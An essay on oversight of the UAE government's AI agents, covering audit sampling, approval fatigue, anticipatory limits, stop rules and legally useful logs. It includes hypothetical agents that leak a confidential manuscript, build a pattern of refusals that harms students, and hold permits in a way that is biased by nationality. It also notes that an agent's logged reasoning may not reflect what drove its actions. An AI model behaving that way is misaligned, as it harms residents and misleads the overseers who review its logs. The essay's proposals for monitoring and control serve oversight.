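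These are sensible choices. Excluding whole services protects people even if auditors miss problems, and connecting all agents in one place makes it harder for a ministry to run one that nobody else knows about. The government could meet the 50% target without touching the excluded services, but the margin isn't large. If the target and the sorting count services in the same way, five in every seven eligible services would have to move by April 2028. If officials are short of the target that spring, they will have a reason to reconsider the excluded 30%.

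### What is on paper

The Cabinet's decisions, the training programme and the numerical targets are official. The control tower, the sorting of services and the livelihood rule are known mainly from Al Olama's remarks on one panel, where he suggested he was mentioning the tower in public for the first time. WAM's report of the Cabinet's decisions six weeks later mentions none of the three.

News reports differ on who made the panel's most important statement on accountability, that the institution deploying an agent is responsible if the agent harms a citizen. Gulf News attributes it to Al Olama, but WAM (2026) attributes it to Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's digital economy minister. If WAM is right, the statement was not a commitment by the UAE. WAM also credits Doumba with the call for agents whose actions people can reverse.

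In August 2026, the National Committee for Agentic AI issued a more concrete design guide for government services that use AI agents. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026), services should get customers' approval before taking any action, let them object or make corrections, and pass exceptional cases to a specialised employee without making customers explain their request again. The government also opened a laboratory on 22 October where ministries can develop and test agents with customers. It assesses whether a service is ready and how good the customer experience is, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). The laboratory would be a good place to plant errors and see whether staff catch them.

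Aben Pagar, a consultant quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, said that Gulf governance frameworks often set out a clear strategy but are less developed in daily operations. He sells advice on digital risk, so he has an interest in finding such gaps, but the public record on the control tower fits his description.

### Tax audits, work permits and the livelihood rule

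The narrow version of the livelihood rule bars an agent from making the decision that affects someone's livelihood. The broad version, which is closer to how Gulf News quotes Al Olama, bars it from affecting a livelihood at all.

Suppose a bakery in Ajman needs a tax refund to pay wages. The AI tax agent finds that two invoices don't match and flags the claim, which delays the refund until an auditor has looked at it. The delay breaks the broad version of the rule, because the bakery can't pay its staff, but it complies with the narrow version as long as the auditor really decides the claim.

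The tax agent's public description, as a tool that helps with verification and review, fits the narrow version, but other statements are harder to reconcile with it. The Federal Tax Authority's director-general said in Zawya's *UAE tax system adopts proactive, smart solutions to serve society* that the authority uses AI for risk assessment and for processing requests. In April its chairman, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, told it to prepare for "self-executing and self-leading" AI and spoke of AI making highly accurate decisions across all aspects of financial management, according to WAM's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026). An agent that chose which businesses to audit would affect their owners even if it never calculated a tax bill. If auditors nearly always confirmed its flags, the agent would in effect be making the decision.

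Work permits raise the same problem. The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026) reports that the government's new assistant, Mira, will carry out transactions for residents and companies from March 2027. Its initial focus includes issuing and renewing work permits. Most renewals are routine, and a quick one helps the worker. But a wrong refusal could take away her job and the income her family depends on.

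It would therefore be better to sort outcomes, rather than whole services, into safe and risky ones, because one service can produce both harmless and ruinous outcomes. An agent could renew a permit or pay a refund, but only a person could refuse the permit, hold the refund or open an audit. This rule is stricter than the narrow version and more workable than the broad version, which would rule out most uses of AI in tax and employment.

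Officials expect all government services to be on Mira before the end of 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026). "All" presumably includes the 30% that Al Olama called too risky. The two statements are compatible if Mira only collects those requests and a person decides them, and the article does mention that the relevant government entity may need to intervene in some procedures.

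### How far this fills the charter's gaps

The charter's sentence left most of the six questions about oversight clauses unanswered. The table applies the same questions to the government's more recent statements.

| Question | What officials have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Every federal agent connects to the control tower; about 30% of services are excluded | Which services are excluded |
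| Who oversees | Agents and humans audit | How many humans, from which body, with what training |
| When | The audit is continuous | Whether a human looks before an action takes effect |
| Powers | Agents have limited permissions and may not decide on livelihoods | Who can stop an agent, and how fast |
| Evidence | A log of actions and reasoning | What the humans sample from it |
| Consequence | Customers can object or ask for corrections | Who hears the objection, by when, and whether the action stands meanwhile |

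The answers on systems and powers clearly improve on the charter. The gap on appeals matters more than it would for a private company, because the federal data protection law, which includes a right to human review, does not cover government bodies.

The number of human auditors would be worth publishing. Suppose federal agents complete a million transactions a month, and 20 auditors each read 40 of them a day. In a month of 21 working days, they would read 16,800, or about 1.7%. If a fault affected 100 people that month, the sample would have an 82% chance of including at least one of them. But if auditors recognised the fault only 60% of the time, the chance that anyone noticed it would be 64%. An auditor who saw a single case might also take it for a one-off mistake.

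Auditing agents can read all million transactions, but they may share the weaknesses of the agents they check, especially if both use the same underlying model. If one misreads a faint date on a contract, the other may too. The human auditors should therefore draw part of their sample from transactions that the auditing agents passed, and the government could plant errors to test both the human auditors and the auditing agents.

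The training programme might supply some of these people. Half of federal staff had completed extensive AI training by October, Al Olama said, and the rest are due to finish by August 2027. The programme's five categories cover leadership, technical skills, specialist roles, the general workforce and support for trainers, and none is specifically for oversight. Nine companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, will help teach it, according to Gulf News' *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. Suppliers know their products well, but they have little reason to dwell on cases where those products failed, and overseers most need to practise on those cases.

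### Abu Dhabi's human decision

The emirate of Abu Dhabi, which has its own government, describes a more traditional arrangement. In a pilot at its food safety authority, AI checks applications to import food against thousands of policy documents and presents its findings for review. In The National's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026), an official said that judgment and decisions remain with a human, and that some complex cases that used to take a few days to a week now take minutes.

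The two statements are hard to reconcile if the review is thorough. Perhaps the old cases spent most of that week in a queue, and an official still reads the important documents. But if a complex case takes five minutes from start to finish, the official has at most that long to judge it and probably relies on the AI's summary of the regulations. The authority could settle the question by publishing how long officials spend on each case and how often they reject the AI's findings.

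### Why approving every step fails

The most obvious way to control an agent is to require approval before each action. Suppose an agent handles 500 work-permit renewals a day and takes 12 steps on each, such as reading the contract, asking the employer for a missing document, charging the fee and updating the register. If an officer spends 30 seconds approving each step, the 6,000 approvals take 50 hours a day. That would require ten full-time officers, assuming each can review for five hours a day.

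In the same 50 hours, the ten officers could spend six minutes on each application as a whole. Approving every step therefore takes just as much time and shows them less, because each request concerns one small action out of context. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, so after several hundred requests to read a contract or update an address, an officer gets used to saying yes and is likely to approve the request that should have worried her. This habit is called approval fatigue. The experiments on rare errors and on screening give good reason to expect it, although they tested people looking for faults in images and decisions, not answering an agent's requests.

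Requiring a person to approve every step also removes the reason for having an agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she reviews each action, she might as well answer the emails herself.

If an academic reviews only the overall patterns in her AI agent's actions afterwards, she may learn of harm too late. In one example, the agent declines each meeting for a good reason, either because the slot is taken or because the topic is minor. Over a week, most of the declined requests turn out to come from students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would never have approved that pattern, but no single refusal revealed it. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to one colleague after another, each with a reason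 to see it, until the confidential work has circulated far more widely than she would have allowed and she can't recall it.

A permit agent could do something similar if it asked for an extra document whenever two records spelled a worker's name differently. Each request would be reasonable, but workers whose names have several spellings in Latin script would be asked most often, so workers from some countries would wait longer for their permits. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that bias is a particular concern in multilingual populations like the UAE's. He recommended auditing models continuously as well as before deployment.

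### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which the overseer does much of the work before the agent starts. The principal, the person or body the agent acts for, writes down the conditions under which it may act. The agent then works within them, and afterwards the principal inspects what it did and revises the conditions. They model this on how a manager delegates a complex task by setting goals and limits, leaving the employee to work, and assessing the result.

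The comparison is flawed, as they point out. A manager can ask an employee whether he sees why something matters, and the employee has learned much of this from years in the profession. An agent has no such background, and a conversation may not change how it behaves. The principal must therefore write down much that an employee would already know.

The written conditions, which Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, usually have four parts. For the permit agent, they might look like this:

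| Part | Permit agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Renew valid permits before they expire. Put correctness before speed. |
| Boundaries on authority | May read employment records, request documents and renew. May not refuse or cancel a permit, or read health records. |
| Considerations for unclear cases | A worker should not lose her legal status because her employer was late. |
| Triggers for handing over to a person | Two records conflict, the worker objects, a case is unlike earlier ones, or holds for one nationality rise by a fifth. |

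The third part exists because no list of rules covers every case. The fourth brings a person back in at points chosen in advance, so officers see perhaps 40 difficult applications a day instead of 6,000 routine requests.

Baum and colleagues describe three kinds of mechanism that can make the agent follow the written conditions. Developers can train or instruct the agent to respect them. They can build limits into its software, such as a gate on which tools it may use. Or they can put controls around it, such as a monitor that halts it. An instruction alone is a poor choice for the most important limits, because a permit agent told not to refuse anyone might still do so, but it can't if it has no access to the refusal function.

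They also say that an agent follows a consideration only if changing the consideration would change the agent's behaviour. An auditor can test this by removing the line about late employers from a copy of the agent and running the same 50 applications through both versions. If the results are identical, the line probably had no effect on those cases, however clear its wording.

When something goes wrong, the same scheme helps to find out where. Perhaps nobody wrote the necessary rule, or the developers configured it wrongly. The agent may have broken a rule that was configured correctly, or an inspector may have missed the problem in last month's cases. Each failure implicates a different person. Baum and colleagues add that the principal must answer for what the agent does even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That seems right for a ministry, which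 chose to use the agent and can change or withdraw it, but it would be harsh on a junior officer who was given somebody else's conditions to supervise.

The proposal is a philosophical argument, and no one has shown that offices that adopt it cause less harm. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the risk that it creates an illusion of control. A ministry could write an impressive agenda, find that nothing triggers a handover, and conclude that all is well when the triggers are in the wrong places. Inspection is the only protection against this, so the ministry should keep it even when money is short.

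The UAE's arrangement is closer to this model than to approval at every step. Excluded services, limited permissions and the livelihood rule all set limits in advance, and the control tower makes inspection possible. The triggers that make an agent stop and call for a person are the least developed part, at least in public.

### Asking only about steps that are hard to undo

An office can require approval only for actions that it could not put right later. If only two of the permit agent's 12 steps need approval, the officers get 1,000 requests a day instead of 6,000, and can spend three minutes on each in the same 50 hours.

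Someone has to decide which of the agent's steps need approval. Even an email may need it, because the office can refund a wrong fee but can't make an employer forget a confidential document that the agent sent by mistake.

Some actions can be reversed only for a while. Holding a permit for a day to check a document does little harm, but holding it for three weeks can have the same effect as a refusal. A time limit would deal with this by renewing the permit automatically for a month if no officer had confirmed the hold after three days. If officers forgot a case, the worker would keep her income, and the government would be only a little less certain about her document.

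The UAE's design guide goes further than this approach by calling for the customer's approval before any action. Mira, for example, will not make a payment without it. This protects residents against unwanted transactions and lets them check details they know best, such as their own address. But a resident can't tell whether the ministry's agent has applied the right rule to her, and her approval does not amount to oversight of a government decision. If Mira asks her to confirm every step, she may also approve without reading and then be told that she agreed to any mistake.

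### Stopping an agent

The harm from a recurring fault depends on how long it continues:

people harmed = people affected per day × days until someone notices and stops the agent

Suppose a software update makes the permit agent wrongly hold 20 permits a day. If an officer stops it the same day, 20 workers are affected. If officers find the fault only in a review after 21 working days, 420 are. Better auditors can shorten this delay, but a simple automatic rule may shorten it more. If the agent normally holds about 30 permits a day, the office could stop it from holding more once it reaches 45 that day, until an officer has looked at them. A fault that adds 20 a day would usually trigger the rule on the first afternoon.

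Yalda Aoukar, an investor on the panel with Al Olama, asked what happens when an agent makes a decision too quickly for a human to intervene. A stop button cannot prevent a single action that fast, though it can still help prevent later ones. The office therefore also needs a limit set beforehand, such as a maximum payment.

Stopping the agent also leaves work half done. It may have charged a fee without renewing the permit, or told an employer that a renewal was complete before updating the register. The office needs a list of unfinished cases, a rule for handling each kind, and enough staff to finish them. It can test these arrangements by stopping the agent on an ordinary working day and timing how long staff take to take over every open case. The UAE government could do the same with the control tower and publish the time.

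### Records that can answer a legal question

When a worker loses her job over a wrongly held permit, even a full log of the agent's actions might not show whether anyone could have prevented it. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can settle such a question only if it labels events in the terms the law uses and records the relationship between events on which the answer depends.

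Suppose the log shows that the agent put permit 3381 on hold at 14:07 and had permission to do so. This doesn't show whether a human could have intervened. The log would also have to record which officer had authority over the agent at that time, whether she received an alert, and how long she had before the hold took effect. If the hold took effect two seconds later and the officer's shift had ended at 14:00, no human oversaw that decision, even if the organisational chart put her in charge of the agent.

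In Janssen's main example, a company has two agents. One may read confidential information about a deal, and the other may send messages to traders. Each action is permitted, so a log of the agents' actions would show no violation. If information from the first agent reached the traders through the second, that would be a violation, but only a record of where each message's content came from could reveal it. A government with a shared platform faces the same difficulty. Mira will handle both health appointments and work permits. If a worker suspected that her medical history had influenced the decision on her permit, a list of the files each agent opened would not show whether it had.

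Janssen predicts that recording more events without these labels and relationships will help less and less. He plans an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions using plain logs, logs that also show where information came from, and fully labelled records. He has not reported any results, so his argument rests on worked examples. These are convincing for the questions he chose, which all concern whether a particular event happened. He excludes fairness because judging it requires looking at many cases together, and he accepts that a well-structured record can still be false or incomplete.

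Auditors should read the control tower's log of "thoughts" with similar caution, because the reasoning an agent writes down may not show what drove its action. To find out why the agent held permit 3381, an auditor should change one fact in a copy of the application, such as the spelling of the worker's name, and see whether the agent holds it again.

For each decision that affects a person, the tower could record five things beyond the action itself:

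- the version of the agent and the limits in force at the time
- the documents and data that the decision relied on, and where they came from
- the legal type of the decision, such as a refusal or a hold
- the officer who could have stopped it, and how long she had
- any objection, and what happened to it.

The fourth item would be the most revealing. If it were empty for most decisions, anyone could tell, without reading the agents' reasoning, that the human oversight was nominal.
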